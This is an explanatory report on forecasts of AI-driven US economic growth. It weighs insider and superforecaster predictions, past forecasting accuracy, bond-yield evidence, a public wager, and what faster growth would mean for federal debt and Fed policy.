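### Who predicts double-digit growth, and when

The best-known forecasts of double-digit growth come from people who work in AI or invest in it. These forecasts refer to different dates, and most are conditional.

| Who | Forecast | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could bring 10–15% growth a year | None given | None given |
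| Jack Clark, Anthropic | US GDP could reach $44 trillion | 2030 | AI keeps improving and spreads quickly |
| Elon Musk | Growth of 15% a year | None given | Mass production of humanoid robots |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | Growth could reach 30% a year or more | The coming decade | AI far surpasses people |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | The economy doubles, more than once | The 2030s | None given |

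Clark's GDP figure of $44 trillion is the most specific claim about 2030. He presented it to finance officials in Bangkok in October 2026 and admitted that it "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). The figure comes from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, so it is not a forecast. Financial Express quotes him as saying that GDP could reach this level if AI models spread through the economy "in the coming year".

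EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) calculates that US GDP would have to grow roughly 10% a year for four years to rise from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion. In the model, GDP would still grow to about $33.5 trillion by 2030 (in 2025 prices) without AI, so AI would add about $11 trillion.

According to *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Musk has also predicted double-digit growth much sooner, within 12 to 18 months. More recently, Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality* reported his claim that the 15% scenario will come true once humanoid robots enter mass production. The Anthropic model reaches 15% without such robots, so Musk expects the same growth for a different reason.

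Douglas's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s is harder to turn into a growth rate. Moll and Imas interpret it as the economy doubling every year, which is 100% annual growth. It could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of about 15% a year, or three, which would require about 23%.

Low growth until 2030 would not prove any of these people wrong, except perhaps Clark and Musk. Someone who expects 30% growth in 2036 can agree with the typical economist that growth will average 2.5% over 2025–2029.

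People at AI companies see new models before the public does and know how much the technology has changed their own work. Moll and Imas suspect that these insiders overestimate growth because they assume the rest of the economy will change as fast as the part they see every day. AI companies also benefit when investors expect enormous growth. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion when Clark gave his speech. The forecasts could still be right, but the number of insiders who make them and their confidence add little evidence beyond the economic arguments they give.

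### A superforecaster who expects 32% growth

Peter McCluskey, the blogger who forecast 32% growth a year for 2030–2050, is a superforecaster who took part in both the main survey and LEAP. He has a good forecasting record and no company to promote. In his February 2026 forecasts for LEAP, reported in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he gave slow AI progress a 3% chance, moderate progress 48% and rapid progress 49%. No other superforecaster in the main survey considered rapid progress as likely as he did.

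He expects AI's effects on the whole economy to become obvious only around early 2030. He also expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s, whether progress before 2030 is moderate or rapid.

McCluskey expects such fast growth for three main reasons. A growing population makes an economy larger, and AI that can do human work has the same effect as very fast population growth. Growth would then depend mainly on how quickly factories can build robots, and he thinks manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year. Finally, he doubts that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies, because it could create new companies that use mostly AI workers and drive older firms out of business.

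The last reason is that more capable AI could speed up its own adoption, for example by starting and running companies. The main survey relies on treating capabilities and adoption separately. McCluskey thinks this is reasonable for the next few years but not over ten years or more. He suspects that most respondents didn't consider how AI in the rapid scenario would speed up its own adoption.

He also wonders why the survey's AI experts expected so little growth. He thinks typical AI professionals would forecast five or ten times as much growth for 2050. He suggests employees who saw the least impact from AI may have been the most willing to take time off work for a long survey. This is possible, since very few of those invited took part, but he has no direct evidence for it.

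His argument about robots is weaker than it first appears. One industry can grow by 30% a year by drawing materials, energy and land from the others, as many young industries have done. For the whole economy to grow that fast, mines, power grids and ports would have to expand at a similar pace, or each dollar of output would have to use much less of them.

McCluskey is also far more confident than Erdil and Besiroglu, who developed much of the same argument in detail. They see about even odds that world growth will exceed 30% in at least one year by 2100. He sees a better than even chance that US growth will average more than 30% a year from 2030 to 2050, and a 90% chance that it will average more than 11%. To be that confident, he has to think that regulation, scarce resources and slow automation are very unlikely to cause even a ten-year delay. After such a delay, the economy would have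 to grow by about 70% a year for the remaining ten years to reach his median forecast.

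## Is there any independent check on who is right?

Nobody can score the survey's growth forecasts until the first period they cover ends, at the beginning of 2030. Until then, the evidence comes from how earlier forecasts turned out, what investors' behaviour implies about the growth they expect, and the odds at which people will bet their own money.

### Past forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

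| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But the four results all reflect progress in the same kind of language model, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend.

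The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they actually did. Two green technologies are weak evidence about robots, but they are a reason not to assume that forecasters who were too cautious about software are also too cautious about power plants and factories.

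More recent AI forecasts have been closer to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts looked ahead only to the end of the year, which is easier than predicting three years of progress.

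LEAP began in 2025, so it has had little time to build a record, but one of its long-range questions already has an answer. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems with a prize of $1 million each (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

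The experts had given this a 60% chance of happening by 2040, so their forecast wasn't wrong, but the timing was much more surprising than the event itself. Someone who spread that 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given it less than a 5% chance of happening in the first 14 months.

### Economists and turning points in productivity

Economists have not been much better at predicting productivity. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, about 3% from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% again over the next decade and a half. Most forecasters missed both the speed-up and the slowdown.

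In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, expected the economy to grow by about 2% a year over the next decade. The economy grew by more than 4% in each of the next four years. By January 2001 the office had raised its ten-year forecast to about 3%, but growth over that decade averaged less than 2%, partly because of the financial crisis. Specialists also missed the slowdown. In late 2004, just as it was starting, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh projected that labour productivity would grow by 2.6% a year for a decade.

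In both cases forecasters expected the recent past to continue. This habit makes forecasts too low before a boom and too high after one. It suggests that economists would be slow to predict an acceleration caused by AI, but not that they are always too pessimistic. In the late 1990s, forecasts were too low by about 2.5 percentage points a year. If economists are making an equally large mistake about the rapid scenario, growth in that scenario would be nearly 6% instead of 3.3%, which would be rapid but well short of 10%.

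### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating growth?

Forecasters who were surprised by AI may need to raise their probability of the rapid scenario, but that alone would barely change the typical economist's growth forecast. That forecast would be far too low only if the economist were also wrong about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and no forecasting question resolved so far tests that.

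Recent history provides weak evidence. From 2023 to 2025, AI repeatedly beat expectations while yearly GDP growth stayed between 2.0% and 3.4%. Someone who foresaw the AI results in 2022 and concluded that growth would soon reach 10% would still have been wrong about the economy. This pattern is consistent with AI spreading slowly, but also with its effects being large and just beginning.

Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on risks by 2100. Its questions for 2030 will be more useful here, because they cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services.

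### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Investors have a reason to get growth right, because they lose money if they don't. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise well before the growth arrives. Economists write this as

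r = ρ + θ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and θ is how strongly they dislike having much less in one period than in another.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this formula to test whether investors expect explosive growth. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 1% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%. If growth is 30%, it is 31%, far higher than anything in modern experience.

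They argue that the link also exists in the data. They use bonds that compensate investors for inflation in several countries, together with surveys of long-term inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and find that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. The United States has issued such bonds only since 1997, so there are few separate 10- or 20-year periods to compare.

The theory has exceptions. Growth that enriches everyone won't stop people saving if they care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI creates new goods so attractive that money stays as valuable to them as before. Uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because people save more when they fear that things might go badly.

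The risk of human extinction also pushes real interest rates up, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A very high real rate could therefore mean that investors expect a boom, a catastrophe or some chance of each. Low rates are easier to interpret, because they suggest investors consider both unlikely.

### How large a probability could bond prices hide?

The rate would be 31% if everyone were certain of explosive growth. A smaller probability raises the rate surprisingly little, because a bond keeps its value if the boom doesn't happen.

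Suppose investors give a boom a probability p, and in the boom everyone is so rich that the bond's payment is worth practically nothing to them. A bond that pays out in T years then keeps at least a share 1 − p of the value it would have had without any chance of a boom. The largest possible increase in its yearly yield (the return to someone who buys it now and holds it) is

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to two common bond lengths.

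| Chance of a boom | Largest rise in the 10-year real yield | Largest rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

The 10-year yield is more sensitive than the 30-year yield, but only to a boom that makes people much richer within ten years. The 30-year yield also covers later booms, but a 20% chance of one would raise it by less than a percentage point, a rise that investors could easily attribute to something else.

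Bond prices are therefore strong evidence against a near-certain forecast of explosive growth, but only weak evidence against a forecast that gives it a 20% chance. McCluskey, for example, sees a 90% chance that growth will exceed 11% a year from 2030 to 2050. If investors agreed with him and θ were 1, the 30-year real yield should be more than four percentage points higher than it would be without AI.

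### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal, though not to levels that would suggest explosive growth. The German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives yields of 2.78% on 10-year and 3.19% on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds for November 23, 2026. The 10-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. It was 1.6% when Chow and colleagues first posted their argument online. Its record is 4.41%, set in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom.

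With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, a 30-year real yield of 3.19% corresponds to growth of about 2.2% a year per person, close to the historical average. This estimate is rough, because no one knows ρ or θ precisely. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March, Halperin said that growth above 10% would certainly push rates up a lot, but that expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect. If he is right, bond prices are evidence against the highest forecasts but can't distinguish a forecast of 2.5% from one of 5%.

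Part of the recent rise in bond yields may have little to do with future growth. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* reported in August that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds so far in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was also on course to borrow about 6% of GDP. When companies and governments compete for the same savings, they have to offer higher returns, even if AI never makes the economy grow faster. Business Standard's *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* lists the war with Iran as another possible cause.

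Expectations about Federal Reserve policy can also move real yields. In November, the 10-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91% within four trading days, while expected inflation hardly changed. Another report in the German series, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes the jump to investors expecting tighter monetary policy.

Strategists at the bank ING have tried to separate these causes. They attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. They attribute roughly 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity and growth, and about 25% to AI companies' borrowing. For every percentage point by which yields rose, growth hopes would then explain 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 points. If θ is 1, investors have raised their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.14 points. The split is one bank's estimate,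 but even if it is too low by a factor of five, the change in expected growth is less than one percentage point.

### How bond yields react to new AI models

Yields change for so many reasons that their level is hard to interpret. One alternative is to look only at the days around important AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) stud­ied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think better AI means faster growth, long-term yields should rise around these dates.

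Bond yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. To test whether this was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. As a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond data forwards or backwards in time. The table shows how often chance alone would produce changes as large as the real ones, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

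| Releases and test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All, shifted bond data | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news only, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Good news only, shifted bond data | 3.0% | 12.0% |

"Good news" means the 17 releases around which the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, shifted toward an earlier arrival of general AI. Yields fell mainly around these releases and changed little around the other 13. The evidence of an effect is fairly good for the shorter period and weak for the longer one.

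It is much less clear what investors concluded. In a standard model, the average release lowered their expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, or most of normal growth, which is hard to believe. Each release could instead have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. But it would be strange if faster AI progress made both less likely.

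Andrews and Farboodi discuss how bond yields could fall while expected growth rises. AI's gains might go mainly to people who own shares, while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out and so save more. Wealthy owners might also save much of what they gain. Or AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. This last explanation has little support, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

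Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the study with a wider set of 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the simplest comparison, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones. Across all models, the change was roughly zero.

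Open and closed models use similar technology, so the belief that better AI means faster growth can't by itself explain why yields moved in opposite directions after their releases. Investors may care more about who will profit, or the release dates may coincide with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that didn't, whereas Andrews and Farboodi did find one. These studies suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but with few releases and much other news, they don't establish how much growth investors expect from it.

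### Moll's bet

People can bet directly on growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on Benjamin Moll's website, describes a wager that he and four others made on X on August 15–16, 2026. They bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

| Bets on growth of 15% | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
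| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The exact condition is that GDP per person in some quarter is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. Recovery from a recession therefore doesn't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18% but would not have passed its old peak.

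The fast-growth side wins as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, but a result between 14.5% and 15.5% isn't final until the statisticians publish their third estimate. The bet counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. All stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has deposited any money, so the bet depends on the participants' reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

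The threshold is high. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4% in 2030, which would be close to 15% per person, so even that might only just reach it. Growth of 12% a year from 2028 onwards would transform the country, but Moll would still win. The bet ends almost four years after the survey's first period does, so Moll's opponents and the typical economist could both be right.

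The blog post *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a similar wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that covers the whole world. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%.

### Why 4 to 1 doesn't mean 20%

MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000. He breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 20%, because 0.2 × $40,000 = 0.8 × $10,000. The odds show only that one side thinks the chance is above 20% and the other thinks it is below. Five people negotiated the odds, so they are not an average of many opinions.

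Even this interpretation assumes that a dollar is equally useful whoever wins. If MacAskill's side wins, the country will be much richer, and an extra $40,000 may matter less. Let m be the value of an extra dollar in the fast-growth world, compared with its value otherwise. The break-even probability is then

1 ÷ (1 + 4m).

| Value of a dollar after fast growth (m) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
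| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |

If someone's income doubles in the boom and θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her, so she should accept the bet only if she thinks fast growth is at least 33% likely. Someone on Moll's side who values money the same way could think fast growth has a 30% chance and still expect to benefit from betting against it. A single year of 15% growth would lower m only to about 0.87 and raise the break-even probability only to 22%, but growth would probably have been high for several years before reaching 15%.

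Money could also become more valuable. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers a world in which people's wealth determines how much AI labour they control. An extra dollar might buy more influence in that world than it does now, so someone could sensibly bet on fast growth even if she thought its chance was below 20%. A charity that works on AI risks might also value money more in a boom, unless the money arrived too late to help. In the worst outcomes nobody could collect on a bet, which is another reason the odds are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

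### Prediction markets

A prediction market can combine the views of many more people. Traders buy a share that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10%. Prediction markets still have the problem with the value of money, and long-term questions add another.

Suppose everyone is certain that growth won't reach 20% by 2030. A "no" share will pay $1 in about four years, but a trader could instead buy government bonds that yield almost 5% a year. Unless the market pays interest on her money, she should offer no more than about 83 cents for the share. The "yes" share could therefore stay at 17 cents even though nobody expects it to pay out.

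A market's price also depends on how its question is worded. *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* asks whether AI will cause growth above 20% in any highly developed country with more than two million people. A small country could reach that number through accounting alone. Ireland's GDP grew by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. The question excludes such cases by requiring AI to be the cause, but someone then has to judge what caused the growth. Its notes set trading to end on December 31, 2025, so its price can't reflect anything AI has done in 2026.

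## What does the disagreement mean for macroeconomic forecasts?

Governments use growth forecasts to plan budgets, and central banks use them to set interest rates. Most of the forecasts they use are lower than the surveyed economists' median of 2.5% a year for 2025–2029. Karger and colleagues compare that median with nine other forecasts. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. They come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Goldman Sachs, the Conference Board and Deloitte. The ninth, from the White House budget office (OMB), is 2.8%.

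An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 2.5% larger after five years, or roughly $800 billion a year at its present size. The gap is wider for 2045–2049, when the economists still expect annual growth of 2.5%, while the two long-range forecasts in the comparison are 1.3% and 1.6%.

The comparison is slightly imprecise because some of the nine project actual GDP and others project potential GDP, which is what the economy could produce with normal employment and normal use of equipment. Six of the nine also date from 2025, so they don't reflect anything AI did in 2026.

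Most of the gap between the economists' and CBO's forecasts comes from productivity. CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by an average of 0.82% a year in 2025–2029, while the median economist expects 1.2%. But the economists expect a smaller share of adults to be working or looking for work, at 61.0% at the beginning of 2030 compared with CBO's average of 62.4% over the five years.

### How official forecasts treat AI

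CBO includes AI in its main forecast and, in its February outlook, cites wider use of generative AI as a reason for faster productivity growth. AEI reports that this adds only 0.1 percentage points a year. Fortune (2026) reports that output will be 1% higher by 2036, which is the same effect accumulated over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 points a year and Arnon's is 0.15, so CBO's figure is at the low end of the published range.

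Even with this help, CBO (2026) expects potential GDP growth to slow from 2.1% a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8% in 2031–2036. It forecasts actual GDP growth of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, when lower immigration holds back the workforce. These rates are close to the 2.0% that the median economist expects if AI progresses slowly. A budget based on them therefore roughly matches the slow scenario, to which the same economists give a probability of only 38.6%.

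The Fed has started to examine AI separately from its forecasts. Ekonomist's *Fed'den 3 aşamalı yapay zeka senaryosu* reports that Fed chair Kevin Warsh told a conference in November that staff were studying several AI scenarios, but stressed that these were not predictions. The Straits Times' *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* reports that in the best scenario, growth stays above its long-run average and workers share in the gains. Other scenarios include higher unemployment and a slowdown caused by disappointing returns on AI investment.

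The White House has been far more optimistic. Lawder and Cowan reported early in 2026 that administration officials expected growth of 3–4% for the year, and that some thought it could top 6% in the first quarter because of investment in factories and data centres. First-quarter growth was 2.5%.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The table shows annualised quarterly growth. Most of the figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026), and the latest third-quarter figure comes from The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026).

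| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The 4.3% growth was the fastest in three years, but it followed a very weak winter. Compounding the four later estimates gives growth of about 2.4% for the whole year, almost exactly the recent average. The revisions also range from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, about as large as the 0.6-point gap between the economists' medians for slow and moderate AI progress.

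Productivity growth has been good but not exceptional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the year. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but only equal to the average since 1947.

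Yearly productivity growth hasn't tracked AI progress either. It rose from 2.0% in 2023 to 3.2% in 2024, then fell to 2.3% in 2025, although AI had become far more capable. Warsh, who is hopeful about AI, said in November that productivity had been strong in recent quarters but had not yet begun a lasting rise.

### Building AI and using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it later proves useful. Much of AI's visible effect on growth in 2026 comes from this kind of investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports annualised increases of 37.4% for investment in information processing equipment and 9.6% for software, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. In *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics describes a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth in 2027 to depend increasingly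 on investment in AI, defence and inventories.

This spending raises GDP by less than the amount spent, because GDP excludes imports. Suppose companies spend $100 billion more on data centres than they did the year before, and $60 billion of that pays for imported chips and servers. Domestic output rises by $40 billion, or about 0.13% of a $32 trillion economy. To add the same amount to growth the following year, companies would have to increase their spending by another $100 billion. If spending stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to the old level, it reduces growth.

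AI should raise output per hour in the many industries that use it, not only in construction and computing. If a law firm's staff can handle twice as many contracts with AI software, the gain lasts as long as they keep using it, even if nobody builds another data centre.

Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, so the investment boom affects productivity figures too. Total factor productivity (TFP) would be a better guide, but the official figures are annual and published late.

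The latest yearly figure for productivity growth, 2.1%, is close to the economists' forecast for slow AI progress, but growth in almost any ordinary year would be too. The 2024 figure of 3.2% matched their forecast for rapid progress. An economy on its way to the rapid scenario in 2030 could still look quite normal in 2026.

### What a single forecast hides

A median can stay the same while the chance of very high growth rises. Imagine a forecaster who considers ten growth rates equally likely: 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.7%, 2.9%, 3.2% and 3.5%. Her median and mean are both 2.5%. After seeing a new generation of AI models, she replaces the 3.5% with 12%. Her median is still 2.5%, but she now sees a 10% chance of double-digit growth, and her mean rises to 3.35%.

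The mean of 3.35% reflects the change, but she doesn't expect growth at that rate. Growth would be lower in nine of her ten cases and far higher in the other. A finance ministry that wants its revenue forecasts to be right on average might still prefer the mean. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power plant would learn more from a range or two separate scenarios, because demand for power would be very different at 2.5% growth than at 12%.

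The survey's economists similarly have an overall median forecast of 2.5% growth but see a roughly 6–7% chance that growth will exceed 5%. A government that sees only the median has no reason to prepare for such growth.

There are also good reasons not to give extreme growth much weight. People find it hard to tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%, but the difference has a large effect on the mean forecast. If growth is otherwise 2.5%, a 1% chance of 30% growth adds almost 0.3 percentage points to the mean, and a 0.1% chance adds only 0.03. Checking which probability is right would take hundreds of comparable forecasts, but the United States has had only about 16 five-year periods since the Second World War.

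Survey averages have the same weakness. In the pooled distribution from 63 economists, double-digit growth has a 1.5% chance in the rapid scenario, and one economist who was certain of it could account for all of that. In a panel of 35, one forecast of 32% instead of 4% raises the average by 0.8 percentage points. One very optimistic forecaster could therefore change a government's forecast more than a dozen cautious economists could.

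Estimates of low probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. The economists' answers about the rapid scenario imply a higher overall chance of double-digit growth than their unconditional forecasts do. Describing a world with highly capable AI in detail may remind people of a possibility they had overlooked, or it may make an unlikely outcome seem more plausible than it is.

Scenarios without probabilities avoid much of this problem. Planners can work out how they would respond to 10% growth without first agreeing on how likely it is. The Fed already takes this approach when it tests whether banks could survive a severe recession that it doesn't predict. But deciding how much to spend on preparing for each scenario still requires at least a rough idea of its probability.

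### An example: public debt

A small difference in growth considerably changes the outlook for public debt. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) reports that CBO expects federal debt to rise from 100% of GDP in 2026 to 108% in 2030 and 120% in 2036. Debt would grow from nearly $31 trillion to $56 trillion over the decade, which implies nominal GDP of about $46.7 trillion in 2036. CBO projects that real growth will average about 1.9% a year from 2027 to 2036.

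Suppose instead that real growth over those ten years equals one of the economists' medians for 2025–2029, that the government collects 18 cents of tax on each extra dollar of GDP, and that it doesn't spend the extra money. At 3.3% a year, the median for rapid AI progress, GDP in 2036 would be 14.6% larger than CBO expects. The additional tax over ten years would come to about $5.9 trillion, and debt as a share of GDP would be

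(56 − 5.9) ÷ (46.7 × 1.146) = 0.94, or 94%.

The table repeats this rough calculation for the other medians.

| | Real growth a year | Debt in 2036, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| CBO's projections | 1.9% | 120% |
| Slow scenario | 2.0% | 118% |
| Unconditional forecast | 2.5% | 108% |
| Moderate scenario | 2.6% | 106% |
| Rapid scenario | 3.3% | 94% |

If the economists' unconditional forecast is right, debt would rise by 8 percentage points of GDP over the decade instead of 20. In the rapid scenario, it would fall. More than half of that improvement comes from dividing the debt by a larger GDP, and the rest comes from tax revenue.

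The calculation overstates the fiscal benefit of growth, because some spending would rise too, such as new Social Security pensions, which increase with wages. Policy can also change the starting point. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* reports that changes in trade policy through July 2026 added $0.9 trillion to the deficits for 2027–2036. That would raise every figure in the table by about two percentage points.

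### If fewer people work

How much AI raises tax revenue depends on who receives the extra income. The federal government relies heavily on taxes on wages, and economists expect fewer people to earn wages if AI progresses rapidly. The table shows their median forecasts for labour force participation.

| | Beginning of 2030 | Beginning of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Unconditional forecast | 61.0% | 58.3% |
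| Rapid scenario | 59.3% | 55.0% |

In the economists' forecasts, labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. That is about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. Some economists fear a much larger fall. The economists' pooled distribution for the rapid scenario gives about a 14% chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050.

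The survey's starting point for participation was 62.6% in January 2025. International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* reports 61.8% for November 2026, so half the fall that economists expected by 2030 has already happened. The economists cited in the article suggest retirement and tighter immigration as causes, so the fall is not good evidence of an effect from AI.

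The growth forecasts already allow for fewer workers, so subtracting the lost output again would count it twice. But the same GDP would produce less tax if more of it went to the owners of AI and less to workers. The survey didn't cover labour's share of income, but in its rapid scenario the median economist expects the richest 10% of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023.

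Labour's share of output was already down to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. GDN Online notes that the share has been falling for decades, partly because of globalisation and weaker trade unions, so AI can't be the main reason.

The debt example assumes that the government collects 18 cents of each dollar of income. That would be the average if it took 24 cents of each dollar of labour income and 9 cents of each dollar of capital income, and workers received 60% of all income, as in the Anthropic model without AI. If workers' share fell steadily by a further five percentage points over ten years, the government would lose about $1.9 trillion, or a third of the extra tax in the rapid scenario, and debt would reach 97% of GDP instead of 94%.

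Higher interest rates could cost even more. Growth in the rapid scenario is 1.4 percentage points faster than in CBO's projections. If real interest rates eventually rose by the same amount, as the simple formula for bond yields predicts when θ is 1, the government's interest bill over the decade would be about $3.4 trillion larger. This assumes the government pays the higher rates gradually, as it replaces old debt. Debt would then be about 100% of GDP in 2036, or 104% if labour's share fell as well. Rapid AI progress would still improve public finances a good deal, but growth alone would no longer bring debt down relative to GDP.

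### Should the Fed lower interest rates because of AI?

The Fed raises interest rates to slow spending when it thinks inflation will be too high. If AI lets workers produce more per hour, firms can pay them more without raising prices, and the economy can grow faster before inflation becomes a problem. *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh argued, before he became Fed chair, that AI could slow price rises considerably. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) praises him for asking whether the Fed underestimates how fast the country can grow.

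The argument works through unit labour costs, which are what firms pay workers for each unit of output:

growth in unit labour costs ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in labour productivity.

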